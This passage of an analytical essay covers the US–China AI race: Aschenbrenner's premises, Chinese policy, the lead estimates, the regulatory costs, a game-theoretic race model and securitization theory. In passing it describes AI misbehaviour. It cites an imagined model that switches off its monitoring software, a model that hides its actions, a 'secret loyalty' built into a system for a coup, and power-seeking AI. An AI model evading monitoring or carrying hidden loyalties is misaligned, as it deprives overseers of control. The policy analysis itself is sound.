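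He considers an earlier treaty fanciful. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a government could win the race by secretly breaking an agreement.

Others have defended parts of this case. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values, as Abiri recounts. After DeepSeek's success with R1, he added that even if the two countries' AI systems were equally good, China could probably put more talent, capital and focus into military uses of AI, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the case briefly on X, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

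Aschenbrenner went on to start a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He stands to profit from a race, but his premises are open to checking. The argument needs five:

- China is racing for the same prize.
- A lead can last long enough to matter.
- Safety rules use up much of the lead.
- China would not restrain itself if the United States did.
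- A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk that racing adds.

### China's aims

China's leaders speak of AI as a contest. On April 25, 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI was a "strategic technology" at the head of a new scientific revolution, and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. In 2018 he told a similar session to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. The computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, as a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

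These statements show that China wants to be strong in AI and to depend less on foreign suppliers, but not that it is trying to reach superintelligence first and dominate other countries with it. In the 2025 speech, Xi also told the Party to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studies frontier AI risk at Cambridge. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe it and others may be exaggerating on purpose. His later article is titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

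Much in Chinese policy supports his view. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through ordinary industries. China says in its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state AGI project would probably require. The Wire China reports no sign of a major investment in an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Private investors put $9.3 billion into Chinese AI in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States.

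Some of China's most prominent scientists also doubt that the American route leads to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, both think a true AGI would have to act in the physical world. Much of this evidence reaches English readers through an article in Transformer. That article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article and the paper should not count as independent sources.

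A defender of the race can answer that Chinese companies spend less because they have fewer chips. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. On this explanation, their strategy is a response to circumstances that can change. The H200 chips that Trump agreed to sell, for example, would ease the shortage. Beijing also makes its decisions in private, and a government with a secret AGI project could publish the same plans about industry.

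Aschenbrenner can also reply that he never said China was racing in 2024. He expected the Party to "wake up" as AI revenues and American data centres grew, and advised the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. No amount of Chinese inaction can disprove a forecast like this, but a forecaster should state what would count against it. Signs to watch for include a sudden concentration of chips and power at a few sites, or new secrecy around leading researchers. By late 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

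The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than the argument needs. China competes hard in AI, mainly for growth and independence, and could pursue superintelligence later. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to do so if Americans keep insisting that the race has begun.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri grants that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help win it. He finds that the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for giving up safety oversight for speed, depends on the assumptions that the lead would last, that the rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first would bring more security than hasty deployment destroys.

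Abiri argues against a durable lead by pointing out, correctly, that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. The figure comes from Stanford's AI Index, which used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. This is a weak measure of who is ahead, because people chatting with two models may not notice which one is better at long programming tasks or at finding flaws in software.

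Measurements from 2026 suggest a larger gap. CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models it tested were four to eight months behind American ones. Percentage gaps can also mislead because they depend on the test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by far more on CAISI's private software test than on a public one. Either the gap widened again after February 2025 or it was never as small as the Arena suggested. Abiri's broader claim that the lead is a matter of months has held up well. China is also behind "but not by years" according to a writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, who studies Chinese technology and doubts that anyone will gain a decisive advantage.

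Abiri gives several reasons why leads in AI shrink. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Developers openly released about two-thirds of the major models of 2023. Researchers change employers and take their know-how with them. In 2022, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

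Even so, a leader can still renew its lead. A country that is always eight months behind eventually gets every capability but never has the best one. How much that matters depends on the speed of progress. An eight-month lead is an ordinary commercial advantage if AI develops steadily, but it could make the leader's systems far more capable than its rival's if AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think the work AI coding agents now do in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this.

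A lead of a few months is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's safety plan. He thought a two-year lead would be comfortable and a two-month lead would leave no margin. On CAISI's estimates, the six-month pause he gives as an example would use up most or all of the lead. CAISI compared released models, and the laboratories' internal systems may be further apart or closer together. But if the estimates are roughly right, the United States does not have the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work.

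Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that it should get one. To that end, he proposes building computing clusters in America and protecting the laboratories from spies, because he thinks China could otherwise steal the key algorithms or the finished models. Strict security slows researchers down and costs companies money. So the best-known advocate of winning first wants a burdensome precaution immediately, because it protects the lead.

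### What safety rules cost

Abiri calls the next assumption "low drag", a confusing name because its supporters believe safety rules cause a lot of drag. They say that compliance takes money from research, that models become obsolete while waiting for approval, and that talent and capital move to countries with fewer rules.

Abiri's evidence against this argument comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", and cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge fees and later reformed the process. He also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration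 policy.

These examples show that a good review process is faster than a bad one. But an AI developer under no federal safety rules would be going from no review to some review, and the examples don't show that this would make it faster. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

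In the most relevant case, Chinese regulators held up Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they finished a security assessment. A delay that long would use up most or all of a lead of four to eight months. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to prepare. A rule may therefore cause much longer delays when it is new than after it is settled.

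Opponents of racing disagree about whether safety slows development. Abiri thinks that well-designed rules can make companies faster, whereas Rendall and colleagues say it is quicker and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. Both can be right, because they have different precautions in mind. A company can write incident reports without delaying anything, but if it must prove that a model will not deceive its operators, it may have to wait for science that does not yet exist. A critic who cites China as a reason to oppose a rule should be able to estimate how many weeks of delay the rule would cause.

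### Whether China would restrain itself

In January 2025, David Sacks asked whether China would burden its companies the way Biden's order had burdened American ones, and answered "Obviously not". By then, China's 2023 rules on generative AI had required security assessments of public chatbots for well over a year. The rules also make companies register their algorithms and keep their models in line with "core socialist values".

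The suspicion behind Sacks's remark still has some basis. The draft of those rules would have required every service to be licensed in advance, but the final version dropped this requirement. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, describes Chinese regulation as strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. In its proposals for global AI governance, China endorses responsible development but warns against any framework that might contain its own progress. The security assessments mainly examine what a chatbot says, so a company can pass one without showing that its model would not resist being switched off.

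The assessments do show that the Party will delay China's own leading companies when it thinks its control is at stake. An AI system that nobody controls would threaten the Party at least as much as a chatbot that gives politically unacceptable answers. Aschenbrenner considered that China's leaders might see AI as a threat and stifle it with regulation, but wrote that he "wouldn't count on it".

Official language on the subject has since become much stronger. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Around the same time, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance that warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence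 explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay is not binding, and Beijing has an interest in appearing responsible to foreign readers. The planning agency's promise will mean more if the new standards cover loss of control and a Chinese company ever delays a model because of them. Still, the essay makes it hard to claim that China's leaders are unaware of the danger or consider it an American fantasy. Aschenbrenner also foresaw that China would take the risk seriously, but he argued that any government worried enough to want safety would also understand how much it could gain by being first.

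A treaty would therefore depend on each side being able to check the other's compliance. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), propose safety standards, verification and controls on computing power to avoid a race they consider self-defeating. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors with little to inspect. If so, an agreement is easiest to verify while frontier models still need enormous data centres. The Cairo Review reports that the rivalry has already hindered progress on an international safety framework, though in 2026 the two governments were considering official talks.

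### What the United States can do alone

Without an agreement, the United States could still act on domestic harms. Sunstein, who separates these from harms that countries share, proposes an AI regulatory commission that would build on existing law to protect property and cybersecurity. He grants that withholding rules as a bargaining chip might be sensible, but he doubts it.

Matt Reardon replied to Sunstein that catastrophic risks have a different structure from pollution. A country can cut pollution a little and get a little benefit. But beyond some level of AI capability, the same conduct may let the winner take everything and also creates a small chance that everyone loses everything.

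Sunstein's distinction is still useful because under it the China argument gives no reason to weaken laws on fraud, intrusion and theft, which narrows the dispute to limits on the most powerful systems. Even there, a country can take some steps alone that its rival has good reason to copy. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, in the same way. No country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so American alignment research, once shared, would lower the risk from Chinese systems too.

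### A Chinese lead compared with the dangers of racing

Aschenbrenner's strongest reason for fearing a Chinese victory is that it might be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who could turn on them. With superintelligence, a ruler could replace those soldiers and police with perfectly obedient machines and use near-perfect lie detection to find every dissenter, so no coup or revolt could succeed. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are and wants to preserve systems in which people can discover and correct their mistakes, so his argument doesn't depend on American values being superior. He admits he doesn't know the Party's intentions but points to its record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

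The first difficulty is that the argument counts against any monopoly on superintelligence, including an American one. Whoever controlled the system, in Washington or at a company, would have the same obedient machines. Amadori and colleagues describe the fear of a "snap coup", which an engineer or an intruder could stage by building a secret loyalty into the system. The reply is that American courts, elections and a free press would make such a seizure harder. That is plausible at first, but a ruler with these powers might soon be able to ignore all three.

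A Chinese lead might also do less harm abroad than Aschenbrenner fears. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argued that authoritarianism is mostly a domestic matter and a poor guide to how a country treats others. The commenter also thought China's best chance lay in industrial automation, where winning looks less decisive. This is only an opinion, but it addresses the question that matters, which is what a Chinese government with better AI would do to other countries.

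Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers of racing: losing anyway, starting a war, and losing control of AI. The danger of losing is easy to forget. At most one country can win, and an American decision to race could provoke a Chinese effort that succeeds.

The race makes war more likely in several ways. Military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so each side might expect to win a war. A side that believed its rival was about to become unbeatable might strike first. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already the most likely place for a war between the United States and China.

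Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that either country would strike first. Both countries have nuclear weapons, an attack might not destroy the other's AI programme, and many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. Their disbelief makes them neglect the danger of losing control, but it also makes them less likely to start a war over AI. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubted the threat from superintelligence, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligent attackers. If he is right, war is less likely and a Chinese lead is less dangerous, because China could not disarm the United States.

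Loss of control is the danger that earlier arms races did not have. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI that seeks power might not gain it, so this is not an estimate of catastrophe. Racing makes the danger worse by shortening the time for alignment research, diverting people from it and encouraging secrecy. Aschenbrenner agrees with much of this and considers a close race the most dangerous situation. Unlike his critics, he believes that the United States can get far enough ahead to slow down and that it would then choose to do so. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing dominance but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

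Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about nearer dangers. He argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, then helps small groups obtain biological weapons, and finally leaves governments without the means to control AGI. Americans could become less safe even without a Chinese lead, because some of these harms would come from American models.

### A mathematical model of the race

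In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety competing developers would give up. In their model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

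A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Taking a win from a rival is worth *se*, because the rival's AI would have worked safely with probability *s* and the team loses *e* when a rival succeeds. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and would now win with a less safe system, which costs it *ε*/*n*.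 The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* / *en*,

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

For two teams with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the formula gives precautions of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 for each team. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have had the same chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5.

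If one team alone switched to complete safety, its chance of winning would fall from 50 percent to 12.5 percent, while the risk of disaster would fall only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. The futility claim is therefore partly right. But a smaller step looks much better. If the team raised its precautions from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk would fall to about 46 percent and its payoff would barely drop, from 0.25 to 0.243.

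The other team's best response would be to raise its own precautions too, to about 0.56, because a more careful rival is slower and leaves less reason to skip precautions. The risk would then fall to 42 percent, and the payoff of the team that moved first would rise to about 0.28, more than it had before. This works only if the other team can see the change and trust it, which is why verification matters so much in the real world.

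The table gives the risk of disaster under other assumptions, including what the teams know about each other's capabilities.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

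A high *μ* means that skill decides the race and that skimping on safety gains little. If Abiri is right that good rules hardly slow developers down, the real *μ* is high and the race gives them little reason to abandon precautions. More teams usually increase the danger. Knowledge of capabilities also increases it, compared with complete ignorance, because teams take more risks when they know they are weak or that the race is close. A single government can make better decisions when it knows how far behind its rival is, but if both governments know, they may scare each other into rushing. This result concerns information about who is ahead, not about what is dangerous.

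The last column of the table also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because a bigger lead allows more safety in this model. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader can take precautions equal to its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows precautions of 0.3 and leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40 percent risk. But halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. People who describe the race as a struggle for national survival raise the enmity, and so reduce the safety that the lead can provide.

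The model assumes a single race with one winner, and it leaves out theft, treaties and regulation. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Enmity never exceeds 1, which excludes anyone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for the United States and China, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

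The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger each cut in precautions adds. Nobody underestimates the risk, rejects a warning or cancels a test. The teams knowingly accept an even chance of disaster because each would rather gamble than let the other win. A race can therefore produce reckless decisions even when everyone believes the safety evidence.

### What the premises can justify

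Suppose that China does turn to superintelligence, that a few months will decide who dominates, and that a certain safety rule would use up most of those months. A government could then reasonably judge that the risk of delay outweighs a known danger, and accept the danger. These premises can justify that judgment for a rule that causes a long delay at a critical time, but not for incident reports or a testing programme that delays nothing.

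The premises about China's aims and the lasting value of a lead affect how much the United States would lose by falling behind. The premise about the burden of rules affects how likely a precaution is to cause that loss, and the premise about Chinese restraint affects how much risk an American precaution removes. In the earlier example of the delayed model, these premises determine how dangerous a model must be before waiting is worthwhile. They don't change the probability of a disaster or the evidence of danger, such as a model switching off its monitoring software in a laboratory.

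Nobody can weigh a Chinese lead against the added risk of racing without estimating that risk. An official who claims a Chinese victory would be worse but refuses to look at evidence about loss of control cannot know whether the claim is true.

According to Amadori and colleagues, serious advocates of racing are more confident than people who fear extinction that someone will learn to control superintelligence in time. These advocates don't usually claim that superintelligence is safe. Only research and tests can show whether their confidence is justified. If the race is as close as they say, developers will have less time for both, and the danger will be greater than it would be without a rival.

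## Securitization and why it might make states resist evidence

A government that treats AI as a matter of national survival may find it hard to estimate honestly how dangerous racing is, even if its officials want to. International relations scholars have a theory of how issues come to be treated this way, and some have applied it to AI.

### The theory of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how people come to treat something as a security threat. Earlier scholars had mostly asked how a state could defend itself against military threats. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks do. Yet of the two, only terrorism has been used since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and wars.

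The theory sorts issues into three groups. Governments leave non-political issues alone and handle political issues under the usual rules, with public debate and a budget. An issue becomes securitized when leaders present it as an urgent threat to survival and win acceptance for measures the usual rules would not allow. A securitized issue can also return to ordinary politics. Wæver and his colleagues generally preferred this because they thought talk of security helps governments escape legal and political control.

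The securitizing actor is the person who declares the threat, usually a minister, a general or someone else with authority. The referent object is the thing said to be threatened, often the state but sometimes an economy, a religion or an ecosystem. The actor needs an audience to accept the claim before taking extraordinary measures, such as assuming special powers or using force. The philosopher John Langshaw Austin had argued that some words, such as "I do" at a wedding, change the world as well as describing it. Buzan and his co-authors applied this idea to security, where declaring a threat to the nation's survival changes what a government can do if listeners accept the claim.

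The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts it, and it is often hard to tell whether the audience has. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, says the original theory barely explained who the audience is or how to recognise its acceptance. Some researchers look for a change in policy, but policies can change a little or a lot. Audiences can also disagree. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support the invasion of Iraq, but Parliament approved it, which was enough to go to war. The review therefore distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, and advises researchers to identify the "enabling audience", the one that empowers a government to act.

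Ordinary talk of competition doesn't meet these conditions. David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, but a country can lose that contest and survive. Aschenbrenner's essay, by contrast, is a securitizing move, because he presents China as a threat to the free world and calls for measures that a normal industry would never face.

The official statements of 2025 fall between the two. In his December order, Trump described a race "for supremacy", a lesser stake than survival, and relied on ordinary tools such as lawsuits. The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws was more unusual, but it needed the Senate's consent, and the Senate rejected it. The chip controls of 2022 come closer to a successful securitization, because the government restricted a very profitable private trade in the name of national security.

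The theory also predicts that talk of survival will give the state more power, whereas Americans often cite the race as a reason for fewer rules. The two are compatible if safety rules are among the usual rules that AI is supposed to be exempt from. But governments deregulate many industries without claiming that anyone's survival is at stake, so deregulation alone is poor evidence that a country has securitized AI.

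### Sears on why great powers fail to protect humanity

Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as humanity. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against threats to everyone. His dissertation covers the 1940s attempts to control atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014, according to the abstract reproduced on a memorial page, *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*.

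Sears found two competing stories about such technologies. In "humanity securitization", the technology endangers everyone and states should restrain it together. In "national securitization", the danger is that an enemy will get ahead. There is no world government to speak for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. If they agree that humanity is threatened, they can act together. Otherwise each fears the others more than it fears the technology, and puts its own power first.

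In his account, which story prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, on the power and interests of the people inside each country who try to persuade its audiences, and on what leaders believe about the threats. All three conditions now seem to favour the national story in the United States. China has been catching up, companies and defence officials have more influence in Washington than scientists who want a treaty, and Trump's advisers have treated foreign control of AI as a greater worry than loss of control.

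Sears's theory explains why states fail to act on evidence, but a state can believe the evidence and still not act. A president could, for example, accept every test result and still put the nation first. In the terms used earlier, the theory mainly explains outweighing, and it would take a further argument to explain discounting or not looking.

The theory may also be circular. If failure means that states did not take extraordinary action for humanity, then states that put themselves first will fail almost by definition. The theory explains something only if researchers can establish how leaders saw the threat before they know what the leaders did. Three cases are also few for testing three conditions. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) instead attribute the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change to how people think about time.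 Presenting something as a threat to humanity's existence means claiming that humanity's time may run out, and they think scholars have overlooked this link.

Framing the danger as a threat to humanity would not necessarily make governments more open to evidence either. Officials who had gained emergency powers to save the human race might resist findings that the danger was smaller than they had thought. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security*, their response to Sears's earlier work, whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

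### The nation and humanity in American texts about AI

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for these stories in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

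One analysis distinguishes two ways of treating AI as a security issue. A writer taking the threat-based approach names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. A writer taking the risk-based approach describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions, usually through regulation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence took a mostly threat-based approach in its report, which mentions China 696 times. Biden's executive order on AI is mostly risk-based. "Regulation" made up 20 percent of the thematic codes assigned to the order but 3 percent of those assigned to the report, while "militarization" made up under 2 percent in the order and almost 11 percent in the report.

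The counts for the whole collection are more suggestive. "Regulation" appeared in the same passage as "risk" 66 times and in the same passage as "adversary" only once, although "risk" was just four and a half times or so as common as "adversary". That fits the idea that concern about a rival displaces attention to safety measures, but it may just reflect a division of labour, since a defence commission's job is to write about enemies. The researchers also chose the 25 texts themselves, and two of them did not treat AI as a security issue.

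Scientists and technical organisations mostly made humanity the thing to protect, though Aschenbrenner was an exception. In 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Buzan and Wæver have suggested that appeals to humanity struggle against appeals to the nation because a nation has a clear rival, which strengthens its members' sense of belonging together, while humanity has none. An AI system that escaped control could in principle be that rival, but people would first have to believe in it.

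### How security status could keep evidence out

The simplest mechanism is secrecy. When a model becomes a military asset, the government may classify the results of its tests. Officials with clearance still see them, but outside scientists cannot repeat the tests or catch mistakes that may later mislead officials. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, warn that military classification adds to companies' existing secrecy. But a company may also show a government in confidence what it would never publish, as American developers do with CAISI. Secrecy is therefore more likely to keep evidence from legislators and the public than from officials.

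A second mechanism is doubt about critics' loyalty. Abiri describes a debate in which "regulatory restraint equals patriotic duty", meaning that a good citizen holds back from regulating. Anyone who reports a danger and asks for rules then risks looking like a friend of China, as Bernie Sanders did to his opponents. The greater damage may happen out of public view. An engineer in a government laboratory might find that a model hides its actions, but soften the report to protect a security clearance. The engineer's superiors would then reasonably conclude that the danger is mild, and so discount it without having dismissed any evidence they were shown. A warning about Chinese spies carries no such risk for the person who gives it, because it demonstrates loyalty. Abiri studies public rhetoric, however, and only testimony from insiders could show whether people have kept quiet.

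The government may also ask the same agency to promote a technology and to judge it, as it does with CAISI. The staff can do both jobs honestly, but the head of the agency decides which tests to run next year and may avoid awkward ones. The same conflict of interest can arise without a foreign rival, as in an agriculture ministry that promotes farming and inspects food. Security status could make the conflict worse by shielding the agency from the courts, journalists and rival experts who would otherwise notice it.

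Officials may also expect more blame for delaying a safe model than for releasing a dangerous one. In the earlier example, a delay halves the probability of disaster, *p*, and raises the chance of losing the lead by 0.1. If a disaster and a lost lead would each do 100 units of harm, the country should wait when *p* exceeds 0.2. Suppose an official would take 100 units of blame for losing the lead after a delay, but only 25 for a disaster after releasing the model on schedule, because everyone else wanted the release too. Waiting then lowers the official's expected blame for a disaster by 12.5*p* but adds 10 for a lost lead, so the official waits only when *p* exceeds 0.8. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the official releases the model even though waiting would be better for the country.

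This is a conjecture about incentives, and the incentives can also favour too much caution. If the public would assign the official 100 units of blame for a disaster and 25 for a lost lead, the official would wait whenever *p* exceeded 0.05, even though that is too cautious for the country. After a terrorist attack, an official would much rather explain an unnecessary search than a missed bomb. The direction of the bias depends on whether people see the rival or the technology as the threat, and a government that talks constantly about the rival pushes the bias towards haste.

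The last mechanism changes what counts as safe enough. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, trace such thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought engineers should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide whether to accept it.

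Engineers use "safety integrity levels" for other safety-critical systems. At the lowest level, a safety function may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail at most once in 10,000 times. The imaginary model that switched off its monitoring software in 5 percent of trials would leave that software at the lowest level, failing 500 times as often as the highest level allows. Whether 5 percent is alarming therefore depends on the threshold, and no government has agreed on one for AI.

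Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled this gap themselves, and have used a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk in military AI. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing what they mean. A safety case, for instance, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. Some AI developers use the term for looser claims, such as a claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving a probability. General tests of what a model can do have similarly replaced tests for a particular job. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima took this approach to generative AI, even though the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models were "not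 recommended for operational use cases".

Securitization would be an effective way to neutralise evidence, because a test result could stop requiring a response without anyone having to deny or suppress it. The argument is strongest for military uses such as choosing targets, where the system has a definite job and engineers can count its errors.

The argument is weaker for loss of control, which Khlaaf and Myers West treat as speculative. They want every safety claim tied to a specific use and a measurable failure rate, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. A government that followed their advice strictly might drop the capability tests that supply much of the evidence about loss of control. Their doubts about what AI models can do also predate the models of 2026. And they put much of the blame on people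 who warn about extinction, so their account is not simply one of officials ignoring experts.

### How security status could help

Starr's career is a reason to doubt that rivalry must lower standards. He developed his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, after helping to build the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right about that history, a country can set strict thresholds while competing in an arms race.

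Security status also brings money and legal powers. Biden's order, for example, could compel developers to share test results because it relied on a defence law. CAISI has no such power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that growing concern about national security brought the Department of Homeland Security, including its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, into work on AI. They also note that a duty to report test results could exist without any claim that survival is at stake, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already have similar duties. But a security claim may be the quickest way to create such a duty, and would probably be necessary for a system that registers and monitors every powerful model.

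Leaders pay attention to security briefings, and some of the measures they take in response protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons. It orders developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which makes other countries safer too. Rules that stop China from copying an American model's weights would also keep the weights from criminals. A government can begin such work without waiting for a treaty, and governments may later find that they share a reason to cooperate.

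For this reason, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that whether people want to protect the nation or humanity matters less than what they say the threat is. A loss of control over AI would harm Americans along with everyone else, so the US government can treat it as a national security threat even if it cares only about Americans. Climate activists have similarly argued, against critics of securitization, that some dangers are serious enough to deserve emergency treatment.

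Attention to a threat can also produce false alarms. *'Securitization' revisited* begins with how George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction. A state on high alert may accept bad evidence against an enemy as readily as good evidence.

### Three rival predictions

These arguments support three predictions. Under general resistance, a state that securitizes AI becomes less willing to accept or look for evidence of any AI danger. Under selective resistance, it resists evidence that its own programme is dangerous but welcomes evidence of danger from rivals or misuse. Under greater alertness, it looks harder for every kind of danger, including losing control of its own systems.

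| Evidence or measure | General resistance | Selective resistance | Greater alertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model has weak safeguards | Officials ignore it | Officials publicise it | Officials publicise it |
| Terrorists could use an American model to make a weapon | Officials play it down | Officials accept it, especially if a fix causes no delay | Officials accept it and delay the model if necessary |
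| An American model switches off its monitoring | Officials play it down | Officials play it down or stop testing for it | Officials accept it and order more tests |
| Money for testing | It falls | It goes to rivals' models and to misuse | It rises for all dangers |

A government's response to findings about Chinese models can help rule out general resistance, but it can't distinguish selective resistance from alertness. That requires seeing how the government responds to evidence that an American system is dangerous in itself and that the remedy would slow its development. The Trump administration's conduct in 2025 already fits general resistance poorly, since Vance warned about hostile regimes and CAISI kept testing for cyber and biological misuse.

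Officials who resist evidence selectively might also differ in what they resist, which could be any evidence of faults in their own country's models or only evidence that supports a delay. Their reaction to a finding that Chinese spies could easily steal an American model would help show which, because the finding reveals a fault in an American model, but fixing it would protect the American lead.

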